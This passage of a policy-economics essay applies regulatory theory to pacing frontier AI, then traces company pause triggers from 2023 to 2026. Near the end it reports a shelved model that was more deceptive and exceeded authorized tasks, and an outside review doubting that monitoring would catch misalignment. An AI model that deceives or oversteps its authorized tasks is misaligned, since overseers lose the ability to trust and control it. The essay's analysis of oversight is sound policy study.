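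Weitzman also found that prices do better when there are many producers with unrelated costs, because a single price shifts the work to those who can do it cheaply. That advantage is small for AI, where a few developers use similar technology. Weitzman's *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (2019) extends the analysis to governments that regulate pollution while anticipating each other's choices. Each government should still compare the slopes of its own costs and benefits, provided the uncertainties are independent.

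Practical limits on measurement can outweigh all of these considerations. Weitzman gives the example of an open-pit mine that pollutes nearby water. Nobody can easily measure what seeps into the ground, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Catastrophe risk from AI is similarly hard to measure, while compute is easier to check, more like the equipment.

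### Punishing the action or the result

*Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules* (Halac and Yared, 2018) compares rules that limit a decision-maker's actions with rules that limit the outcomes of those actions. Its main example is a central bank that likes inflation more than the public does. An instrument-based rule ties the bank's interest rate to a formula. A target-based rule lets the bank choose the rate but punishes it if inflation is too high.

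In the AI case, a developer chooses a pace after receiving an imperfect signal of the ideal pace. Later, everyone sees how far the chosen pace exceeded the ideal. The planner can punish the developer, but doing so hurts the planner just as much.

The best instrument-based rule in this model fixes the pace at the average ideal. This rule makes no use of the developer's signal, but the planner never has to punish anyone. The best target-based rule applies the harshest punishment if the pace turns out to exceed the ideal by more than a set amount. The developer then uses its signal and restrains itself, though it still aims for a slightly excessive pace. Because the signal is imperfect, the planner sometimes has to punish a developer that was merely unlucky.

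Halac and Yared prove that a target is better than a fixed pace if and only if the decision-maker, here the developer, has precise enough information. Suppose the ideal pace has a standard deviation of 1, the developer's bias is 2, and the harshest punishment imposes a loss of 10 on each side. Apart from punishments, the planner's loss is half the squared gap between the actual and ideal pace. Fixing the pace then gives her an average loss of 0.5. If the developer's signal has a typical error of 0.3, a target reduces her average loss to 0.29, and she punishes about 2.4 percent of the time. At an error of 0.5, her average loss under a target is 0.56, so fixing the pace is better. The two rules do equally well at an error of about 0.46.

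A stronger bias towards going ahead favours the fixed pace, because holding the developer back then takes more frequent punishment. Harsher punishments favour the target, because the planner needs them less often. The case for limiting inputs therefore fits AI developers that lean strongly towards going ahead and don't understand their own models well.

Punishment after a catastrophe comes too late, so a target for AI has to be based on something observable beforehand, such as near misses or an assessor's estimate of the hazard.

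The best rule in Halac and Yared's model is a hybrid with two limits on the action. The decision-maker is never punished for staying within the lower limit and always punished for exceeding the upper one. Between the limits, it is punished unless it meets the target. A developer with a good signal sets a pace above the lower limit because it will probably meet the target, while one with a bad signal stays at the lower limit.

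An AI version might let every developer use up to 100 units of compute, allow up to 300 if assessors put the risk below a stated level, and forbid anything beyond that. Some US policymakers and economists favoured a similar arrangement for interest rates after the 2008 financial crisis, when inflation stayed near its target even though the Federal Reserve had departed from the usual formula.

### Four ways to pace a developer

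The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes four rules that the US government could impose on leading AI companies:

- **Pause:** companies use all their compute to serve customers with existing models.
- **Compute floors:** at least 70 percent of compute serves customers and at least 25 percent goes to safety research.
- **Lag:** only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may help with AI research.
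- **Risk cap:** no company may incur more than a 1 percent existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The pause is the simplest to enforce and would serve as a stopgap. The compute floors require auditors to determine how each company uses its compute, and safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable. To address this, the AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The floors would also change as regulators measured capability, so the plan combines an input limit with test scores.

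The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option if regulators can carry it out well. Fixed compute shares add most of the extra time early, when models are relatively safe, whereas a risk cap slows developers most when danger is highest. The cap also rewards precautions other than slowing down, such as withdrawing a model that has misbehaved or using a safer design that needs more compute.

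But a risk cap depends on judgement. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones against a company it disliked. The proposed cap is also very loose by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### A risk ceiling with a deadline

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both low risk and limited delay when it doesn't know how much protection safety research will produce. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator is instead uncertain about what a firm will learn about danger.

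Capability, F, starts at 0 with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends at 1 with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A developer divides its compute, K, among customers, capability research and safety research. If x is the share for capability research and s the share for safety research, then in the numerical scenario:

- capability grows at the rate φ(F)√(xK), where φ rises with F because better models speed up research
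- safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate a × 0.086 × y(s) per month, where y rises with s and a is the unknown productivity of safety research
- the hazard is [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard of running the current model and k is the step hazard of each advance. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion.

The regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The 12-month limit represents the time a rival would need to catch up.

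The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the results follow from those judgements and are not estimates of actual risk. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The AI Futures Project suggests that a risk cap could cut this to about 40 percent. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and infers how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. This "fitted productivity" corresponds to a = 1. The ceiling is 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each.

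Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would occur after about 11 days on average. That hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. Even with all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so complying with the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.

The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If productivity is below 0.57 (17.2/30) of the fitted value, no rule can keep both promises. Even above that level a rule may fail to keep them, because the calculation leaves no compute for developing the final model.

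### Learn first, then replay development

One way to keep both promises is to do the safety research first. The developer stops advancing for 12 months, puts all its compute into safety, and then follows its original development path exactly a year late.

This works well because compute keeps growing. In the scenario it doubles every six months, so after a year the developer has four times as much. Capability research that took half of its compute at the start of the year now takes an eighth. The other seven eighths can go to safety research while development proceeds.

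Gan shows that this plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan neither finds a rule that works nor shows that none exists. The plan's risk of catastrophe is 2 percent if productivity equals the fitted value and 8 percent if it is 0.69 of that value. Proceeding at full speed with the fitted productivity carries a 75 percent risk.

If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The plan's risk is much lower because safety knowledge keeps the hazard well below the ceiling until near the end.

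The risk therefore depends heavily on how the developer meets the ceiling. Suppose it continues at full speed until it reaches the ceiling and only then slows down and moves compute into safety. At the fitted productivity, the delay is still a year, but the risk is 64.5 percent. Full-speed development doesn't reach the ceiling until month 13, when the models are already dangerous and little time remains to learn. A regulator who adopts a risk cap should also require early safety research.

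Early research is valuable only if its results still apply to later models. If half the knowledge becomes useless as capability rises from 0 to 1, the plan needs a productivity of 1.07, which is more than the fitted value. Waiting for stronger models can then make sense, especially if they also make safety research more productive. In a related example where half the knowledge fades and research becomes three times as productive, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is month 9.2. Starting then lowers the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. But a late pause may come after the hazard has exceeded the ceiling.

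### What customers give up

If all spare compute goes to safety, customers receive no service for 30 months. They lose all the service value of the first two years but only 13 percent of the five-year total, because full-speed service resumes after development ends and growing compute makes the later years worth far more. If development would have taken 36 months at full speed, the five-year loss is 43 percent.

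Stronger evidence about safety research reduces this loss. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the developer can learn for only 7.5 months and then keep 39 percent of its compute for customers. The five-year loss falls to 4.1 percent, although customers still lose about half of the first two years' services. This plan leaves an 8 percent risk at the fitted productivity, so part of the reduction comes from accepting more danger.

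Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate under every rule. Under the plan that gives customers nothing, compute would have to grow 32-fold in 30 months while the developer earned nothing from its models, so investors or a government would have to pay for it. If compute grew more slowly, the developer would need a larger share of it to repeat the original path, which would leave less for safety.

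### Six rules compared

Gan adds two rules to the AI Futures Project's four. One is a pause in which the freed compute goes to safety research, an idea suggested by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's case for slowing down. The other is a safety floor that takes compute from customers rather than from capability research. The table shows how many percentage points each rule cuts from the 75 percent risk. Every rule involves a year of delay except the safety floor, which involves none.

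| Rule | What outsiders must observe | Fall in risk at fitted productivity | Fall in risk at a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | How the company uses its compute, and its published safety research | 58.6 | 15.3 |
| Pause with safety research | That capability research stops and safety compute does safety research | 54.8 | 20.8 |
| Safety floor | How the company uses its compute, and its published safety research | 29.1 | 7.4 |
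| Pause, all compute to customers | That no compute trains or improves models | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| Risk ceiling, met by slowing down | The hazard itself | 10.5 | −24.5 |
| Lag on research models | Which model does capability research | 6.8 | −12.1 |

The negative numbers are increases in risk. When safety research is weak, the ceiling and the lag mainly keep the developer at high capability for longer, where running the current model is already dangerous.

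The two rules that reduce risk most both require outsiders to recognize safety research. Regulators can detect compute and tell training from serving customers more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research. The all-customer pause avoids that problem but loses most of the risk reduction. If regulators can make publication work as the AI Futures Project hopes, compute floors would reduce risk substantially without anyone having to estimate the hazard.

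Rules that fix compute shares work like an order in Weitzman's model. They keep the dates the same however productive safety research is, so the risk varies. The risk ceiling instead limits the risk in any month and lets the dates vary. A ceiling that requires 12 months of delay at the fitted productivity requires 25 months at half that productivity and 52 at a quarter, far beyond the deadline.

Fixed shares can also increase the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, compute floors would raise it by 5.4 points, because development would take longer without becoming safer. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because the developer would resume with more compute and spend less time at the dangerous levels. The result for the pause assumes that advancing twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month. If the danger rises more steeply than that, the faster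 development after a pause could cancel the benefit.

### If assessors misjudge the hazard

A risk ceiling requires someone to measure the risk continuously. The AI Futures Project proposes averaging the estimates of several assessors, each with the same access to the company as an employee. It notes that existing outside assessments have gaps, and that one by the evaluation group METR contains no numerical risk estimates.

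Learning first and then replaying development is easier to enforce, because the regulator can fix the schedule and compute shares in advance. Inspectors check how the developer uses its compute and don't have to measure the hazard each month. But the regulator still needs estimates of the hazard and safety productivity to decide whether the schedule is long enough.

Suppose every model is twice as dangerous as she believes. The developer then needs one more halving, and the lowest productivity at which the plan works rises from 0.69 to about 0.79. If every model is ten times as dangerous, it rises to about 1.03, so the plan fails even at the fitted productivity. The plan therefore works despite moderate errors only if safety research is about as productive as Gan's scenario assumes. Amodei argues that current models have greatly increased that productivity, which is encouraging but doesn't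 give the regulator a number to use.

Many forecasters put the chance of catastrophe well below 75 percent. Gan reruns the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 percent and gets the same productivity requirements of 0.57 and 0.69. The requirements stay the same because the ceiling tightens in proportion, falling to about 1 percent a month in the 25 percent case. Keeping the original ceiling would make compliance much easier but would guarantee little.

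### If the lead is shorter than a year

The 12-month deadline is also a judgement, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would take to catch up. That estimate is longer than the current US lead of four to eight months because much of China's progress comes from copying US models and using algorithms discovered in the US.

With the same ceiling but only six months of delay, the minimum productivity for any rule rises from 0.57 to about 0.72, and the minimum for learning first and then replaying development rises from 0.69 to about 0.91. A regulator who knows only that productivity is at least 0.8 could therefore keep both promises by learning first with a year's lead, but not with six months'.

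The lead could also change during the pause. A US slowdown would give Chinese companies less to copy, and US companies could use the time to protect their models from theft. But the leader's capability stays fixed during the learning year, while a rival may still be advancing. Gan's model leaves the rival out, so it can't show whether the rival would slow down too or cause the catastrophe itself.

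The AI Futures Project would relax the risk cap if China accelerated. Speeding up might keep the United States ahead but would leave less time for safety research when the developer was most eager to hurry. A rule that allows this should state in advance how much evidence of a rival's progress it requires and how far the cap can rise.

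## Pause triggers at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company pause rule in September 2023 and has rewritten it several times since. In the theory's terms, the company is both planner and decision-maker, because it wrote the trigger, runs most of the tests that determine whether it has fired, and can change the rule at any time.

### The 2023 commitment

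The rule, known as the Responsible Scaling Policy, paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Once a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic had to have the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft in place. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It defined ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels, which were meant for more dangerous models, largely blank, hoping to fill them in when it knew more.

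Anthropic's policy also had an exception, which became broader over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, compares the wordings. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation if it used this exception.

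Other parts of the rule proved hard to apply. The first version called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions. After finishing one round of tests three days late, it also lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

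### When tests show neither safety nor danger

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its newest model posed a low risk of helping a novice make a weapon, though it hadn't shown that the model could do so. A preset trigger determined which safeguards were needed, and the company used its discretion to treat doubt as sufficient reason to apply them. The safeguards were ready, so it didn't have to pause.

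This is the best evidence that a trigger can work as its designers intended. To meet the standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Holden Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025 and later led the policy's rewrite. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the rule, since the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. He is less sure that this particular protection deserved so much effort.

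Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the standard it was about to apply. The ASL-3 security rules had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but from 14 May 2025 they excluded all sophisticated insiders. According to Karnofsky, some staff had thought the standard required protection against such people, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. The change may have corrected a drafting mistake or relaxed a requirement just before it became binding.

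The doubts about biological weapons never cleared up. Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0 of the policy describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

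This undermined a second purpose of the thresholds. Anthropic had hoped that reaching one would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Suppose the danger level is 70 on the earlier capability scale from 0 to 100, and tests can rule out danger only below 45 and prove it only from 90. A trigger at 45 would stop the developer in time but convince few outsiders, while a trigger at 90 would convince almost everyone too late. Unless better tests narrow the range between 45 and 90, no single trigger can both stop the developer in time and persuade outsiders to act.

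### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. There was a "zone of ambiguity" in which it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a capability threshold, the political climate favoured competitiveness over regulation, and no single company could provide the safeguards that the policy's higher safety levels would probably require. The research organization RAND had judged that the highest of its own security standards, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, wasn't yet achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies.

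Anthropic justified changing its pause rule mainly by pointing to competition. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company changed the rule because it expected this situation, which it says hasn't yet arisen.

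The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The ASL-3 safeguards remain in the company's own plans, but protection against theft by state-backed hackers is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and to issue a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy no longer commits Anthropic to pause, although version 3.1, in April, made it clearer that the company can still pause whenever it thinks fit.

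Anthropic set a minimum for its safeguards and left itself free to choose anything above it. This resembles the savings floor, except that economists set that floor high enough to force some people to save more than they otherwise would, while Anthropic set its minimum at what it was already doing. The minimum can keep the company from weakening its safeguards, but it doesn't oblige the company to become more careful as its models improve.

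Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling out this capability was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. The timing looks suspicious, although Karnofsky had been arguing for a rewrite since February 2025.

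### The incentive not to declare

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy discouraged honesty. Reaching a high threshold would have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Karnofsky, writing from inside the company, says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the higher thresholds, because declaring that one had been reached could have badly damaged Anthropic with little visible benefit to the public. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, so his account is evidence of pressure but not of false reports.

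In the savings problem, the planner must design the options so that each type prefers the one meant for it. A pause trigger that relies on the developer's own report does not meet this condition if the developer loses more by reporting than by staying silent.

Suppose a developer would lose 10 units of value by pausing. If it crosses the capability threshold and says nothing, there is a 20 percent chance that outsiders find out, in which case it would lose 20. Its expected loss from silence is 4, so it stays silent under a strict rule that requires a pause. Under a mild rule that requires only extra safeguards, it would lose 3 by complying, so it would declare that it had crossed the threshold. Now suppose a pause prevents 8 units of harm and the safeguards prevent 3. If the developer pauses only when the evidence is too plain to deny, and that happens in a quarter of cases, the strict rule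 prevents 2 units of harm on average, compared with 3 under the mild rule.

The mild rule may not be the best available. If audits raised the chance of discovery to 60 percent, the expected loss from staying silent would be 12, and the developer would declare even under the strict rule, which would then prevent the full 8. The incentive that GovAI describes therefore supports outside verification at least as much as milder consequences. Anthropic made the consequences milder first, and made outside review mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

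### Revisable goals and their critics

Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer made the case for if-then commitments, now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he had believed. A company that commits to the wrong thing will either waste effort on it or obey the letter of the rule and ignore its purpose. He wants the greatest reduction in risk relative to the burden on the business, partly because he expects a backlash against rules that are very burdensome and achieve little.

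He says a voluntary pause was never a core aim of the early policies, which were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. None of these aims needed an unbreakable promise to pause. When he helped the evaluation group METR promote the idea in 2023, its proposal already included an escape clause that let a developer continue if rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent it. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

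Anthropic could have kept its old rule and used such a clause when the time came, but Karnofsky gives several reasons for preferring a rewrite. He doubts that announcing this would have alarmed anyone while the evidence was ambiguous. Other companies might have learned that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Until then, Anthropic's staff would have had two conflicting plans, one based on what would make risks very low and the other on what the company could do.

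He thinks that people work hardest toward goals that are ambitious but achievable. Protection against misuse was such a goal, but preparing for the higher safety levels felt like a choice between desperate long shots and ordinary incremental work. Under the new system, missing a goal brings embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews, but doesn't stop the company from training models.

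The Roadmap has had some success by this standard. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so, with a deadline of January 2027. It met the goal in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). But Anthropic chose the goal because it looked achievable, so meeting it is weak evidence about what would happen if safety and business seriously conflicted.

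Critics reply that a commitment its maker can rewrite isn't a commitment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A LessWrong discussion of the same title quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying he never gave the policy the slightest credence. Karnofsky answers that the rewrite took a year of hard work, so the company can't change the rule at will. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause.

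The theory supports part of each position. Karnofsky can imagine circumstances that would justify a unilateral pause, but he has little confidence that anyone could define them in advance, because they depend on politics and on which evidence other people would find convincing. That difficulty is a good reason for discretion. But the people using that discretion work for a company that loses by pausing, and a year's delay restrains them only if the temptation passes within the year. Karnofsky doesn't want rules meant to restrain a company whose staff don't care about safety, since he thinks nobody understands the risks well enough to write such rules.

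Williams and Freund were hostile to version 3.0 at first but became more favourable. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still expect that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund suggest that it could at least have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the riskiest releases.

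### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Eleven other companies have published frameworks since Anthropic published its first. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 version with two of these, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, misaligned AI |
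| What a threshold requires | Company safeguards and published risk reports | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | An internal body must accept the case for safety before general release |
| Preset halt to development | No | Yes, if AI can improve itself at the "Critical" level before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No |
| If rivals are less careful | Stronger measures are recommendations for the whole industry | It may relax its safeguards, if it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival | Its use of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

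All three companies thus make some of their caution depend on their rivals. OpenAI's framework is the closest to the original idea of an if-then pause, but OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached the level that requires one. OpenAI also faced the zone of ambiguity in July 2025, when it applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, without definite evidence that the system had reached the High capability level. Like Anthropic two months earlier, OpenAI relied on a preset threshold to determine the safeguards and used its discretion to apply them in a doubtful case.

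### A threshold met without a pause

On 10 November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold requires AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the difference. If a normal year brought a ninefold increase in compute and algorithmic efficiency combined, a year at twice that pace would bring an 81-fold increase.

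Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Its policy allows this because the threshold covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place. A trigger based on expectations therefore works like a buffer. Anthropic needed one, since it had admitted a week earlier that in the past it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

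The measured acceleration was very close to the threshold. In August Anthropic had put it at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations thought it probably hadn't. Anthropic's forecasts for future models are partly secret, so outsiders can't check the November decision as METR checked the August one.

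In this case a preset trigger fired, based partly on a judgement about the future, but it didn't require a pause. It committed Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and outside review of its Risk Reports. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. Karnofsky had expected that a similar declaration under the old policy would force Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own.

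Anthropic declared a threshold less than nine months after making the declaration much less burdensome, as one would expect from the GovAI argument. But its research had also sped up in the meantime, and a company selling shares can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Any of these could explain the declaration.

### Delays that no published threshold required

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported that it shelved the release in September after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. The reported problem was bad behaviour rather than a dangerous capability, so it wasn't the kind of trigger that if-then commitments describe. Although OpenAI applied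 a standard, it set that standard itself, ran the tests and decided how to respond. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

METR's review of Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low was also discretionary, since the company's policy didn't yet require an outside review. METR published its conclusions in October. Its best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It had little confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If limited capability keeps the risk low, each advance weakens that protection, and Anthropic may not notice when it becomes inadequate.

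That month Anthropic addressed the pace of development itself. Its new Roadmap promises a policy framework on the subject by January 15, 2027, or an explanation if it decides not to publish one, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic set this goal voluntarily, and the deadline commits it only to publishing one or the other.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that capabilities should advance at a rate that gives risk prevention time to keep up. On 30 November he announced several measures the company had already taken. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said it would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't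 satisfactory by then. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models as well.

These decisions were also discretionary. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the training delay. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that the delay allowed the company to move staff into security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Protection therefore improved during the delay, as it must for a pause to be useful, but the number of repairs doesn't show how much the risk of catastrophe fell.

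Karnofsky had predicted in February that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. The policy didn't require the November delays, so they don't contradict his prediction, but they do show that a company may slow down somewhat without being required to. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks of delay very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

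Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project forecasts a much smaller effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). In his model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A company can delay its next product by six weeks while hardly slowing the research that leads to more dangerous ones.

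### The 14-day speed limit

Amodei also wants a law that would limit how quickly AI can improve itself. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Until such a law exists, Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment.

A waiting period limits the pace of development but leaves developers free to choose how to do their research. It works even if no one knows the danger level. Anthropic still has to decide which models must wait because they advance the frontier, but that is easier to judge than whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Declaring that a model advances the frontier also means waiting only two weeks, so Anthropic has little incentive to hide it.

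Lifland estimates what the waits would achieve if developers applied them throughout the period of rapid progress he expects.

| Wait before a new model may help AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland welcomes the waits but considers them too short, and would rather limit the compute used for AI research. He favours pausing that research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

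The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. A driver who only slows down is still heading for the edge. Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that even if six generations of models remained before humans lost control, a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days. In the stopping model, his argument holds unless the fog may lift or the brakes may improve on the way, and 84 days is very little time for either.

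Amodei thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was impossible. This promise comes with no trigger, test or outside judge. However, he wants governments to be able to block any company's models that pose an unacceptable risk, including models used only internally. He would therefore accept a restriction that Anthropic no longer imposes on itself, if a government imposed it on his rivals too.

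Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread to its competitors, an effect he calls a race to the top, and acknowledges that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field and that the practices that spread are still woefully inadequate.

### Present bias, new information or rivalry

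The theory supports commitment most strongly if present bias drove these changes. The narrower security standard of May 2025 and the removal of the pause commitment both fit that explanation, since a present-biased company tends to abandon a careful plan as the sacrifice it requires gets closer. The delays of late 2026 fit less well, because Anthropic accepted immediate sacrifices that its own rule didn't require. But even a present-biased company will sometimes pause, if the sacrifice is small enough or the benefit large enough.

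New information was part of why Anthropic changed its rule. In 2023 it didn't know how ambiguous its tests would be, or how a safety rule would affect its staff. Some of its other reasons were older. Karnofsky says he had already thought that protecting models from state hackers would be unachievable if powerful AI arrived soon, and that by 2026 the lack of strong regulation was no longer new information. A reason the planner already knew can't by itself explain why the decision-maker later wanted a different rule.

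The early policies also included escape clauses for rivalry, but rivalry could still have become a stronger reason as competition intensified. Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own. Rivalry would produce this difference, but so would present bias, because the longer wait lies in the future and the shorter one begins now. Disregard for harm to outsiders would also produce it if the company expects the law never to pass.

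A law that bound every developer equally would help separate these explanations. If Anthropic then kept to the longer wait without complaint, rivalry would look like the main cause of its earlier self-restraint. If it asked for a shorter wait as each deadline approached, without new evidence about the risks, present bias would be more likely. A US law wouldn't bind rivals abroad, which would complicate the comparison.

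The evidence is also thin and one-sided, since most of it concerns Anthropic, whose own staff supplied most of the reasons. Anthropic was under pressure from investors, worried employees and the prospect of regulation when it announced its delays, and nobody can observe what it would have done without that pressure. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that a trigger was in the right place, because a trigger far below the danger level and one slightly above it would have looked the same so far. Anthropic replaced its pause commitment before the higher thresholds forced it to choose between stopping and using the exit clause, so the commitment was never tested in the situation it was written for.
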